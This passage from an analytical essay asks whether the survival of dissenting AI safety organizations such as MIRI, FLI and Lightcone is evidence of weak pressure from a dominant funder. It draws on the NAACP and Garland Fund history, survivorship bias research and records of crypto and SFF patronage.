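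In 2026 he revived the idea behind Lightspeed on a larger scale. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka 2026) announced a platform on which donors choose which evaluators to trust and split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other donors matched it. Moskovitz offered about $5 million, with $10 million over the first year if the round went well, and six smaller donors brought the tentative total to about $24 million. By November the Lightcone Commons website reported that the first round's grants had been decided.

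Most of that money passes through Lightcone to other groups, so it shouldn't be counted as Lightcone's own budget. Lightcone keeps a 3% fee, or $450,000 to $750,000 on the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka expected to move. Four such rounds a year would bring in $1.8 million to $3 million, more than the dominant funder's average yearly support under the 2023 grants. These figures are upper limits, because large donors pay a lower rate and Lightcone waived the fee on the Long-Term Future Fund's share. The fee also has to cover the cost of handling the grants.

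In 2024, Lightcone was still operating, but it had lost one program and its plan to widen the field's funding was on hold. Two years later the plan had resumed, and Moskovitz was among the donors even though Habryka had criticized him publicly at length. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moskovitz punishes critics. Still, the refusal seems to have delayed Lightcone by about three years, during which the field stayed more dependent on the dominant funder than Habryka wanted.

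### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

An organization can also keep growing while its agenda moves toward a donor's. Historians disagree about whether this happened to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the American civil rights organization, around 1930. Megan Ming Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that it did. She calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to influence what a movement's organizations decide to do.

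The donor was the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund. Young Charles Garland had refused an inheritance of about $1 million until Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away. Garland told the directors not to use conditions or promises to control the groups they funded. The fund's first grants to the NAACP, about $3,400 in 1922 and 1923, supported a campaign for a federal law against lynching, which the NAACP had already chosen to pursue.

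Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's monthly board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and coded how often the board discussed labor, education, voting, and lynching or mob violence. Violence received the most attention in every year up to 1931. After that, education rose sharply and came to dominate. She traces the change to a May 1929 decision by the Garland Fund's directors to stop taking applications and pay only for projects that their own members or committees sponsored. The fund's assets were dwindling, and its treasurer, Morris Ernst, had complained that the directors had no clear purpose.

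Lynching dropped off the fund's list in the budgets that followed. In October 1929, a committee proposed a plan for about $300,000 that set aside $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item. The plan that the board approved in 1930, by six votes to five, offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, and nothing for lynching. In a 1924 memo, James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the fund's board, had ranked the campaign against lynching first and school funding last.

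Francis's most vivid evidence is the correspondence of Walter White, the NAACP's negotiator. In January 1930 White sent Johnson a list of the organization's activities that put racial violence first and left out education. In March Ernst scolded him for delay. White asked Ernst to say exactly what he wanted, promised to supply it, and sent a draft, remarking "I have no pride of authorship". Francis reads the delay as deliberate resistance. That is plausible, but in the March passages she quotes, White complains about vague requests and repeated demands for cost estimates, and does not object to the focus on schools. The letters are better evidence that the NAACP complied with the fund than that it opposed the choice of issue.

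The NAACP's finances help explain why it went along with the Garland Fund. Before the Fund, it had never had a foundation grant or a donor who gave $1,000 or more. Francis argues that funders gain the most influence when an organization is young or short of money and other donors are scarce. She also concedes that the campaign against lynching continued, though it narrowed from targeting Congress, the president and the courts to targeting Congress alone.

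The main objection comes from John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020) summarizes a published exchange in which Witt argued that the NAACP's leaders had quietly used the fund's money for an agenda they already held. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, Witt (2025) now thinks who captured whom matters less than how the groups around the fund changed one another, which he calls "mutual remaking". Black organizations learned about organizing from the labor movement, and labor organizers learned how much the racism of white unions stood in their way.

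Witt also describes a divided fund. Its Communist directors and Baldwin opposed the NAACP grant, wanted to support other groups, and lost by one vote. Garland himself thought the gifts to the NAACP were not radical enough (Witt, 2022, *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*). So the NAACP moved toward the preferences of one faction on the board, which included Johnson of the NAACP.

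The amount of money fits neither account well. After the stock market crash, the $100,000 grant shrank to barely $30,000, according to Witt, yet the NAACP's lawyers kept up the campaign until the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. A grant that small could not have held an organization to one issue for over two decades if its leaders had wanted another. But it paid for the lawyer who drew up the plan, and his successor chose to concentrate on schools because of the reduced budget. A brief shortage of money may have set the NAACP on a course that it later followed out of conviction.

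Witt lists some of the legal scholars who support Francis's claim, and the dispute over motives remains open. Whatever the motives were, the shift in the board's attention is enough to question whether an organization's survival shows that it was free of funder influence. The NAACP continued to exist as a legal entity and its legal program grew, so someone who looked only at those measures would see no sign that a funder had influenced it.

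The NAACP took the fund's money, whereas most AI safety dissenters get little or none from the dominant funder, so the closer parallel is with that funder's current grantees. Habryka wrote in 2024 that FAR AI, a research nonprofit, seemed unhappy that the funder kept pushing it toward training newcomers and away from intellectual work it thought important. His account is secondhand, and he added that FAR AI depended on the funder less than others did. Testing it the way Francis tested her claim about the NAACP would require board minutes or internal plans from before and after the grants, which nonprofits rarely publish.

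### Scoring the dissenters

The table applies the four measures to five AI safety organizations as of late 2026. The budget column has the most gaps, though it is the only column that would show whether a dissenting organization is thriving or barely surviving. The agenda column records only public positions, so a group that privately wants something bolder would look unchanged.

| Organization | Did it diverge before or after the dominant funder's money ended? | Legal existence | Budget | Programs | Agenda |
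|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Before, in its work on other funding channels; its most detailed criticism came after the cut | Yes | Grants from the dominant funder fell by about a third a year in 2023; total unknown | LessWrong and Lighthaven continue; Lightspeed Grants stopped, and a successor opened in 2026 | Interrupted for about three years, then resumed |
| MIRI | Probably after | Yes | Unknown | Work on persuading governments now comes before mathematical research | Changed in 2024, away from what the dominant funder favors |
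| Future of Life Institute | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Lobbying and grantmaking continue | Still seeks binding law |
| ControlAI | Unknown whether it ever had a grant | Yes | Unknown | Outreach to legislators and the public continues | Still seeks a ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Unknown whether it ever had a grant | Yes | Unknown | Volunteer protests continue | Still seeks a worldwide pause |

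## Survivorship bias and the organizations that are missing

Premise 3 of the inference from survival is that the dissenting organizations still running fairly represent all those that diverged from the dominant funder or wanted to. Studying the surviving organizations more closely cannot test this premise, because any organization that would contradict it is not among them. Judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be seen is called survivorship bias. Finance researchers have measured it carefully because it makes investment funds look better than they are.

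### The size of the bias in mutual funds

Mutual fund companies tend to close their worst funds or merge them into better ones, so anyone who averages the past returns of today's funds leaves out many of the worst records. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided this by taking the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and following them until 1993, whether or not they lasted. When one fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received.

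They then compared the survivors' average risk-adjusted performance with the average for all funds on the list. The survivors' average was about 0.9 percentage points a year too high, which compounds to about 16% over 17 years. The gap was wider among small funds than large ones. The estimate depends on the method, and an early draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart 1997) gave the range of their results as zero to two percent a year.

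The bias also depends on how long researchers watch. In the 2002 version of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues studied 2,071 American stock funds between 1962 and 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. The bias was 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but about one point a year in samples longer than 15 years. They explain that a fund usually closes after several bad years, so a fund that has a bad year near the end of a sample is often still open when the sample ends. The same delay could affect AI safety groups. MIRI turned to persuading governments less than three years ago, and an organization with reserves can keep operating for some time after its income falls.

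Even this database was incomplete. Carhart and colleagues could not find an exact closing date for 250 of the closed funds, and for 53 of those they found no return data, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source. They expected these gaps to make their estimate of survivorship bias too low.

Survivorship bias is a worse problem for studying dissenting organizations than for studying investment funds. A researcher who looks only at surviving funds still sees good and bad returns, and gets an average that is somewhat too high. With dissenting organizations, the researcher is trying to measure survival itself, and a list of surviving organizations has a survival rate of 100% whether the true rate was 90% or 10%.

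### Who is missing from the list

A list of surviving dissenting organizations leaves out the would-be dissenters that closed, conformed, or were never founded.

Of the missing organizations, those that closed are the easiest to find. The AISafety.com directory's map of the field has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, according to *Map of AI Safety v2*, the announcement of the current version. But the graveyard can include only projects that someone noticed while they were running. A closure also reveals little about funder pressure unless the reason is known. AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers to the field, shut down in July 2023, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. A commenter on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* attributed the closure entirely to a lack of funding, yet the dominant funder favors this kind of work.

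Organizations that were never founded leave much less evidence behind. This has long been a difficulty in organizational ecology, the sociological study of how organizations are born and die. Singh and Lumsden (1990) point out in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* that before a founding there is no organization to study, and that failed attempts are hard to tell apart from successful ones still under way. Researchers therefore usually count an organization only once it operates or has formally incorporated. If someone drafted a plan for a lobbying group, heard that no funder would support it and took a job elsewhere, the planned group would not appear in such a count.

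Closures can also affect how many people start organizations. Singh and Lumsden describe a theory in which a few failures encourage new organizations by freeing up staff and money, while many failures discourage founders. If that holds for AI safety, strong pressure might cause many closures at first and then very few, because hardly anyone would still be starting organizations. A small number of closures is therefore compatible with both strong and weak pressure.

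Organizations that conformed still exist, and some are doing well. Their founders may have wanted to campaign for a ban on superintelligence but set up a group to test AI models instead, because they expected the dominant funder to dislike the campaign. Such a group appears on the map as an ordinary research organization, and only its founders know that it might have been a dissenting one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

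How much the missing groups matter depends on how many there are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups set out to diverge from a dominant funder. Four have a patron, and each has a 90% chance of surviving whether pressure is weak or strong. The other 16 have no patron, and each has a 60% chance of surviving if pressure is weak and a 10% chance if it is strong.

The expected number of survivors is:

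- under weak pressure, 4 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.6 = 3.6 + 9.6 = 13.2
- under strong pressure, 4 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.1 = 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2

These totals are far apart, but people who argue from survival rarely know the total. They usually know of a few survivors, say at least three. The easiest way to find the probability of at least three survivors under strong pressure is to add the probabilities of zero, one and two survivors and subtract the sum from one.

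| Survivors among the 4 groups with patrons | Chance of that number | Survivors allowed among the other 16 | Chance of that under strong pressure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 2 or fewer | 0.789 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.0036 | 1 or none | 0.515 | 0.0019 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | none | 0.185 | 0.0090 |

The last column adds up to about 0.011, so the chance of three or more survivors under strong pressure is about 98.9%. Under weak pressure, the chance of fewer than three is about seven in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.01 to one in favor of weak pressure, which is almost no evidence. The ratio is so close to one mainly because of the patrons, whose four groups alone produce at least three survivors about 95% of the time.

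The mix of survivors is more informative. Groups with patrons make up a fifth of the groups that start, but they would make up about 27% of the expected survivors under weak funder pressure and about 69% under strong pressure.

Now suppose an observer knows that, of all 16 groups without a patron, two survived and 14 failed. A group is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 times as likely to survive under weak pressure as under strong pressure, and 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 times as likely to fail under strong pressure as under weak pressure. The two survivors therefore favor weak pressure by a factor of 6² = 36, while the 14 failures favor strong pressure by a factor of 2.25¹⁴, or about 85,200. Dividing 85,200 by 36 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2,400 to one for strong pressure. If five of the 16 groups had survived, the evidence would have supported the two hypotheses almost equally.

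The observer still sees two surviving groups that had no patron. Whether they are evidence that funder pressure is weak depends on how many groups tried to survive without one. The next table changes only that number, keeping the two survivors and every probability the same.

| Groups without a patron that tried | Survivors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7 to 1 for weak pressure |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 to 1 for weak pressure |
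| 7 | 2 | 1.6 to 1 for strong pressure |
| 10 | 2 | 18 to 1 for strong pressure |
| 16 | 2 | 2,400 to 1 for strong pressure |

Conformity can make funder pressure look weaker than it is. Suppose 16 founders without a patron wanted to diverge, but ten of them guessed at the funder's reaction and chose a safer project. The other six went ahead, and four of their organizations closed. A complete record of openings and closures would show two survivors out of six, which leans slightly toward weak pressure. An observer would need to know about the other ten founders to see that only two of the 16 intended dissenters were still dissenting.

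An observer who has no idea how many dissenting organizations started learns almost nothing about funder pressure from the number that survived. If it is equally likely that four or 16 started, the chance of seeing exactly two survivors is about 17% under weak pressure and 16% under strong pressure.

The figure of 2,400 to one also overstates the evidence in any real case, because it assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the field lost a major donor, and a shock like that can close several groups at once whatever the dominant funder does. Fourteen failures with a common cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to 14.

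### Studying every organization, including the failures

Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by following a whole population from a fixed date. Baum and Oliver (1991) did this for child care organizations in Metropolitan Toronto from 1971 to 1987, to learn whether ties to established institutions helped them survive. In this kind of study, researchers identify all the organizations open at the start of each period, record which ones fail during it, and compare the failure rates of those with and without such ties.

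Baum and Oliver found that organizations with these ties were significantly less likely to fail, and that the advantage grew as competition intensified. The benefit also depended on the characteristics of the organization and on how legitimate outsiders considered the tie. If they had looked only at the centers open in 1987, they could have counted how many survivors had ties, but they could not have determined whether organizations without them had failed more often.

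For AI safety groups, the closest counterpart to these ties would be a relationship with the dominant funder or a patron. If the pattern carries over, such a relationship would matter most when many groups compete for the same money. This is a guess, because child care centers are a different kind of organization. They sell a service to parents and generally need a license, so officials have a record of every one that opened, whereas AI safety groups aren't licensed and have no such record.

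To avoid survivorship bias, a study of AI safety groups would first need a list made before anyone knew how the groups would fare. Some partial lists exist. *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*, an announcement by the incubator Catalyze, gives the founders, location, intended legal structure and aims of new groups. Earlier versions of the AISafety.com map could supply others. But the announcement covers only groups that Catalyze chose to help, and the map shows only groups that got as far as having a name. To find groups that were planned but never founded, researchers would need rejected grant applications from several funders, or interviews with people who gave up on a plan. Applications alone would miss anyone who never applied because they expected a refusal.

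The researchers would also have to classify each group's strategy from documents written at its founding. The coders should not know which groups survived, because they might otherwise describe the failures as misguided or the survivors as safe. Every year the researchers would record each group's income by source, whether it had a patron, and whether its strategy had changed. They would need a rule for whether a group that changes strategy counts as a new organization. MIRI, for instance, could count as one continuous organization, or as a research institute that ended in 2024 and an advocacy group that began the same year. The second rule would add an ending and a founding to the data even though no office closed.

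Researchers also need to compare the survival rate of dissenting groups with that of ordinary groups. Suppose two in ten dissenting groups without a patron last five years. That looks like pressure if six in ten ordinary groups of the same age and size last that long without a patron, but if ordinary groups do no better, it looks like the normal failure rate for small nonprofits. Even a large difference would not prove that the funder caused it, since dissenters might have worse plans on average. The dominant funder's internal records could help separate the two explanations, because researchers could use them to compare applicants that fell just short of its cutoff for a grant with those that barely cleared it.

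The study should also record how much money each group needed. Singh and Lumsden review a theory called resource partitioning, according to which specialists on the edges of a market fail less often when a few large generalists dominate its center. Similarly, in a field that one funder dominates, a protest group run by volunteers might do well because it needs little grant money, while a dissenting research institute with 30 salaried staff might not raise enough. The protest group's survival would then be a poor guide to the institute's chances. The theory concerns organizations competing for customers, though, and nobody seems to have tested it on groups competing for grants.

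A small population would limit what any such study could detect. With 16 groups, a difference between survival rates of 0.6 and 0.1 would be obvious. But if strong pressure lowered the rate only from 0.6 to 0.4, the expected number of survivors would fall from 9.6 to 6.4, and chance alone would often shift the count by two in either direction.

### What the survivors do prove

The survivors are still informative, because one counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible, however many failed organizations we cannot see. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI openly pursue strategies the dominant funder does not favor, so a critic who tells a prospective founder that nobody can do this is wrong. Their survival also shows that the funder does not have a veto over the whole field, as a sufficiently dominant funder might.

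Lists of well-known dissenters also leave out some survivors. Stop AI uses nonviolent civil resistance to seek a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, and Global AI Moratorium calls for a worldwide halt to large training runs. Both were active in March 2026, though they are much less famous than the organizations people usually cite. Small groups like these may be barely surviving, but Premise 2 requires only that they last, and counting each one slightly narrows the gap between the number that tried and the number that survived.

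An organization may also be missing for reasons other than funder pressure. Some plans are bad, and some founders abandon an idea because a colleague persuades them it would fail, not because they fear losing a grant. Others get tired or find a better job. Perhaps few people wanted to campaign for a halt to AI before 2023, when the newest systems made the danger seem closer, in which case most of the supposed missing dissenters never existed.

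Young organizations also fail often, whatever their funders think of them. Organizational ecologists call this the liability of newness. Singh and Lumsden judged that most of the evidence supported it, although some studies found that the effect of age changed after accounting for other differences between organizations. New organizations have to work out who does what and win support away from established rivals. In the invented example, a group without a patron might therefore survive weak pressure with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. With everything else unchanged, two survivors out of 16 would then favor strong pressure by less than four to one, not by 2,400 to one. Much of the apparent evidence from the failures came from assuming that most small groups would have survived if left alone.

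Critics of the dominant funder therefore need evidence too, because anyone can explain away a survivor by imagining enough unseen failures. They can make their claim testable by naming projects that people dropped, with dates and the advice those people received. Defenders can test theirs by finding groups that diverged without a patron and asking how many others started alongside them.

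## The crypto donors and Jaan Tallinn behind the survivors

Three of the best-known dissenting organizations, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Lightcone, received large sums from a few people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency or technology startups. Public records show many of the amounts. This support counts against premise 4 of the inference from survival, which holds that only weak pressure explains why the dissenting organizations lasted.

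Patrons like these matter because they improve an organization's outside option, the money it can get elsewhere. An organization that has reserves R, spends S a year and receives F a year from everyone except its dominant funder can last R ÷ (S − F) years if that funder refuses it. With $2 million in reserves, $5 million in annual spending and $1 million a year from other donors, it has six months. With $20 million in reserves, it has five years, which is longer than PauseAI has existed.

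### MIRI's reserves

MIRI attracted cryptocurrency money long before it turned from mathematics to persuading governments. In 2017 an Ethereum investor gave it $1.01 million, its largest donation until then, according to a MIRI newsletter that the Future of Life Institute reposted. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* reported that in 2021 an anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a stable-value currency. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. Buterin then gave 1,050 ether, Ethereum's own currency, worth $4,378,159, which MIRI called a "surprise donation".

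The anonymous investor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The limit seems to have applied only to timing, because MIRI's accounts list a time restriction separately from gifts for particular projects. When MIRI changed its strategy in January 2024, it could therefore pay for the new work with money it had received under the old one.

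*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an appeal on LessWrong, reports that the institute spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. The $2.5 million allowance covered between a third and a little under half of a year's spending. The two gifts of 2021 totaled almost $20 million, enough for between two and a half and nearly four years.

In 2024, its first year of open divergence, MIRI covered most of its spending from reserves. According to its *Financial Statements*, it spent $6.48 million that year and received $173,568 in contributions and $422,338 in grants and contracts. These gifts and grants covered about 9% of its spending, and investment income brought in another $1.4 million. Its net assets fell by $4.4 million, from $19.7 million to $15.2 million.

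At that rate, the $19.7 million would have lasted about four and a half years, until mid-2028. MIRI could have reached the end of 2026 even if donors had never given more than they did in 2024. Its survival so far would have been about as likely under strong funder pressure as under weak pressure, so it is little evidence for either.

MIRI would not necessarily have been broke without its $20 million in crypto gifts, even though its reserves were $19.7 million. It ran no fundraisers between 2019 and late 2025, and says this was because the support it received in 2020 and 2021 made them unnecessary. Part of that support was a grant from the dominant funder. Without the crypto money, MIRI would presumably have asked more people for donations or spent less. But it would have had to do so before telling Washington to halt AI development, and its leaders would have known that a new strategy might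 put off old donors.

The last installment of the anonymous gift became available in 2025 and equaled about 73% of MIRI's $7.66 million in spending that year. In line with MIRI's new priorities, spending on outreach had more than doubled, from $1.8 million to $3.8 million, while research spending had fallen from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. New contributions and grants had recovered to $2.3 million, about 30% of the total.

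Several people gave this money, but the exact number is unclear. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000, five of them cryptocurrency investors or developers. It lists one anonymous Ethereum investor for 2017, another for 2018 and 2021, and a third for 2026. But the 2021 announcement identified that year's donor as the person who gave $1.01 million in 2017, so the first two may be the same person. The 2026 investor is probably the anonymous donor whose $2.9 million gift appears in MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), alongside $10 million from Moskovitz.

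Lifetime totals are clearer for the named donors. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $5.4 million from Buterin, $1.6 million from Tallinn and $3.4 million from SFF. Tallinn's support, given directly and through SFF, therefore comes to about $5 million.

### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

FLI was a small organization before 2021. Elon Musk funded its first grant program soon after its founding. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* compiles FLI's tax filings, which show total spending of about $11 million from 2014 to 2020. In 2020 FLI spent $469,000 and reported no salaries.

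In 2021 Buterin gave it cryptocurrency that press reports valued at $665.8 million. The tokens were Shiba Inu, a joke currency named after a dog breed. Its anonymous creators had sent about half the supply to Buterin's public wallet without asking, apparently for publicity. The price soared in the spring of 2021, and Buterin, who did not want the tokens, gave many away and destroyed most of the others.

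FLI's filings are consistent with the reported figure, recording $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, more than 1,400 times what FLI had spent the year before. FLI calls Buterin its "largest donor by far". But $665.8 million was roughly what the tokens were worth when FLI received them. FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales that year and had $537.1 million at the end of it.

In the next year's accounts, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears to have given away nearly everything. Its *Statements of Financial Position* and the activities statement filed with them record $372.7 million in grants to charitable organizations in 2022 and an investment loss of $150.8 million. FLI had $11.6 million left by December and $1.2 million a year later.

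More likely, FLI moved most of the money to a related organization that holds it as an endowment. The 2024 figures are the clearest sign. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* reported only $85,000 from individual and new donors that year and said the endowment covered the rest of its $17 million in spending. But FLI's tax filing for that year shows $21.1 million in contributions, far more than donors outside the endowment can account for. FLI's 2023 and 2024 filings also show that a related organization, not FLI, paid Tegmark's salary.

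The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs almost entirely on one gift. In 2024, other donors gave $85,000, half of one percent of its spending. The current edition of FLI's *Finances* lists spending of $46.2 million in 2025 and again attributes the gap between income and spending to the endowment. That spending included $5.8 million for media and outreach and $5.0 million for staff.

The largest item, $26.7 million, was grants to other charities, which makes FLI one of the field's larger funders, not far behind SFF. If all of it went to AI safety and the funder bulletin had included it, the dominant funder's share of the 2025 total would drop from about 72% to 69%. MIRI also lists FLI as a donor, with lifetime gifts of $412,252, though some of that may date from before 2021.

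FLI's survival is therefore almost no evidence that funder pressure is weak. FLI needed no grants, so no funder could have closed it by ending one. It already had its endowment when it published its open letter on pausing large training runs in March 2023, so it took little financial risk.

### Tallinn and the S-process

Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn invested the money he made from Skype in other European startups and was an early investor in the London AI company DeepMind. It also reported that a rival publication had estimated his wealth at $900 million in 2019. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Kemp worked when he and Cremer wrote *Democratising Risk*, and has sat on FLI's board since it began.

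Most of the grants from Tallinn that outsiders can trace go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which chooses them by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and SFF's guide for 2026 applicants describe the steps.

1. An organization fills in a form that also requests a "speculation grant", a smaller sum that SFF can pay within about a month. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve these grants. An applicant normally needs one to enter the main round.
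2. Evaluators called recommenders read the applications. In 2025 there were twelve, six on a general Main Track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness, though any of them could back any applicant.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for every application showing how valuable the next dollar would be. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he would value letting each of them direct another dollar.
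5. Software uses all the curves to simulate how the money would flow. It also creates an artificial recommender from the average of the human ones.
6. Tallinn can adjust the resulting amounts before SFF announces them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the curves work. A recommender has $300,000 to divide between two groups. The value of a dollar to group A starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. For group B it starts at 6 and also falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $300,000. The first $200,000 goes to A, because the next dollar is worth more to A than to B until A has that much, when it is worth 6 to either. The recommender splits the remaining $100,000 evenly, so A ends with $250,000 and B with $50,000, and a further dollar would be worth 5 to either.

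The S-process can help a group that most evaluators dislike, because a recommender who places a very high value on its application can fund it from the share of the budget that Tallinn lets that person direct. Under a majority vote, the same application would get nothing. SFF says it designed the system to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable.

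The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives totals for each round through 2024. The yearly sums rose from $2.0 million in 2019 to $5.4 million in 2020 and $19.4 million in 2021, fell to $18.1 million in 2022, and reached $42.3 million in 2023. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone's short-lived program. SFF distributed about $24.0 million in 2024.

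In 2025 SFF recommended $34.3 million, above its own estimate of $10 million to $20 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a forum post that sorted the 89 recipients by subject, put AI's share at 86%, about $29.5 million. For 2026 SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million, but that includes $6 million to $12 million for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

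### Which dissenters Tallinn has backed

MIRI received the third-largest recommendation in 2025, $1.607 million, and Lightcone the fifth-largest, $1.311 million. Recommenders in the Freedom Track supplied 97% of MIRI's money, while those in the Main Track supplied 95% of Lightcone's. If the Main Track had decided alone, MIRI would have received $46,000.

SFF also listed most of MIRI's award, $1.392 million, as a matching pledge, which would pay one dollar for each dollar that other donors gave. MIRI later claimed the match. Lightcone's award included a $500,000 pledge that would pay 25 cents per dollar, so Lightcone needed $2 million from other donors to collect all of it. More than a quarter of the money in the whole round was conditional in this way. SFF says the pledges are meant to make grantees less dependent on a single source.

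Lightcone's $1.311 million was not far below the $1.48 million yearly average from the dominant funder's 2023 grants. Lightcone is also listed as the charity receiving a total of $1.2 million for four other projects, but that money isn't part of its own budget.

Encode, a student-founded group that campaigns for AI laws, received $516,000, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track. It is less clearly a dissenter, since campaigning for AI laws does not by itself put a group at odds with the dominant funder. The Center for AI Policy, PauseAI and ControlAI have no published 2025 awards, but SFF lists only most of its recommendations, and some of these groups may not have applied.

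| Organization | Money from patrons | How it compares with spending |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $15.6m in tokens and $4.4m from Buterin, 2021; up to $1.6m from SFF, 2025; $2.9m from an anonymous donor, 2026 | The 2021 gifts equaled about three years of spending at the 2024 rate |
| Future of Life Institute | Tokens from Buterin, 2021, reported at $665.8m | Other donors covered about 0.5% of spending in 2024 |
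| Lightcone Infrastructure | Up to $1.3m from SFF, 2025 | Unknown; about nine-tenths of the dominant funder's yearly average under its 2023 grants |
| Encode | $516,000 from SFF, 2025 | Unknown |
| ControlAI, PauseAI, Center for AI Policy | None on SFF's 2025 list | Unknown |

SFF funds more than dissenters. In 2025, MIRI and Lightcone together received 8.5% of its money, and much of the rest went to groups that do the kind of work the dominant funder likes. For example, SFF recommended $1.0 million for RAND, a think tank whose hardware security studies the dominant funder advertises. This overlap is some evidence that Tallinn's recommenders judge each group on its work rather than simply funding those the dominant funder rejects.

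### How much was luck

The value of the 2021 gifts depended on cryptocurrency prices. MIRI's tokens sold for about $5,200 each, and Buterin's ether was worth about $4,170 a unit. A year earlier ether had traded at around $200, so Buterin's 1,050 units would have brought in roughly $210,000, less than two weeks of MIRI's spending at its 2024 rate. Buterin would probably have given a different number of units at a different price, but a donor whose fortune has just multiplied has far more to give. MIRI reported that crypto-linked donors gave substantial support in past boom years, and suggested that falling prices in late 2025 may have reduced their giving.

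FLI was luckier still. Its largest gift came in Shiba Inu tokens, which did not exist before August 2020. The gift depended on strangers sending the tokens to Buterin and on a craze for dog-themed currencies that peaked within months. FLI then lost about $274 million on its assets in 2021 and 2022, some 41% of what the tokens had been worth, but still had hundreds of millions of dollars to give away or put aside.

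This makes the survivors less independent of each other than they look. Buterin gave to MIRI and FLI in the same year, and the same rise in crypto prices enriched both him and MIRI's anonymous investor. Counting MIRI and FLI as separate tests of funder pressure is a mistake, like counting the organizations that closed because FTX collapsed as separate failures.

When the donors gave in 2021, FLI had not yet called for a pause in training large models, and MIRI had not yet made a halt its first priority. Both organizations still had money from those gifts after their positions changed. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of its past funders would also support its work on communications and governance. A founder starting in 2024 with MIRI's new strategy would not have had such savings.

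Personal acquaintance helped too. Tallinn co-founded FLI, had given to MIRI himself, and has a direct say over how much influence each SFF recommender has. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025 were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, which supplied most of MIRI's award, had once given MIRI $25,010. In an earlier round, recommenders who declared a conflict of interest with a group stayed out of the discussion of it and could not fund it. The Main Track's tiny award to MIRI is consistent with a similar rule. Still, these connections suggest that the circle is small, and a group that nobody in it knows has to persuade recommenders through its application alone.

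Knowing someone doesn't prove unfair favoritism, though. Mowshowitz's old donation suggests he believed in MIRI before he had anyone else's money to spend, and SFF has not published which Freedom Track recommender wanted to fund MIRI.

### Whether a patron is a reward for merit

A defender of the inference can accept all of these figures but dispute what they mean. MIRI and FLI may have found patrons because they were good at their work. If so, other dissenters could find patrons in the same way, and a strong organization could overcome the dominant funder's refusal.

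MIRI's record supports this. If the 2021 announcement is right, the institute's anonymous investor gave $1.01 million, watched it for four years, and then gave about fifteen times as much. Buterin had given more than $1 million before 2021. Donors with quite different views have also supported MIRI, including the Thiel Foundation, which gave $1.6 million, and nearly 4,900 people and organizations have contributed over its lifetime. MIRI is unlikely to have won support so often by pure luck.

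Tallinn's money is also more open to newcomers than private gifts are, because anyone with a charity or a sponsoring charity can apply to SFF, except in countries it considers hostile to the United States. Rejected organizations may apply again in a later year. SFF tells applicants its recommenders change between rounds, so a second application will probably reach different people. SFF has also spent more than it planned in most rounds, which suggests good applications can increase the budget.

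These reassurances have limits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names six recommenders, three of whom served again in 2025. They included Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, the two publicly named Freedom Track members, so a group the pair had turned down would have faced them again if it reapplied. SFF also states that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Such a grant is the usual way into the evaluation, so the figure is not an acceptance rate. It leaves out applications that failed this first test, and SFF's guide does not give their number.

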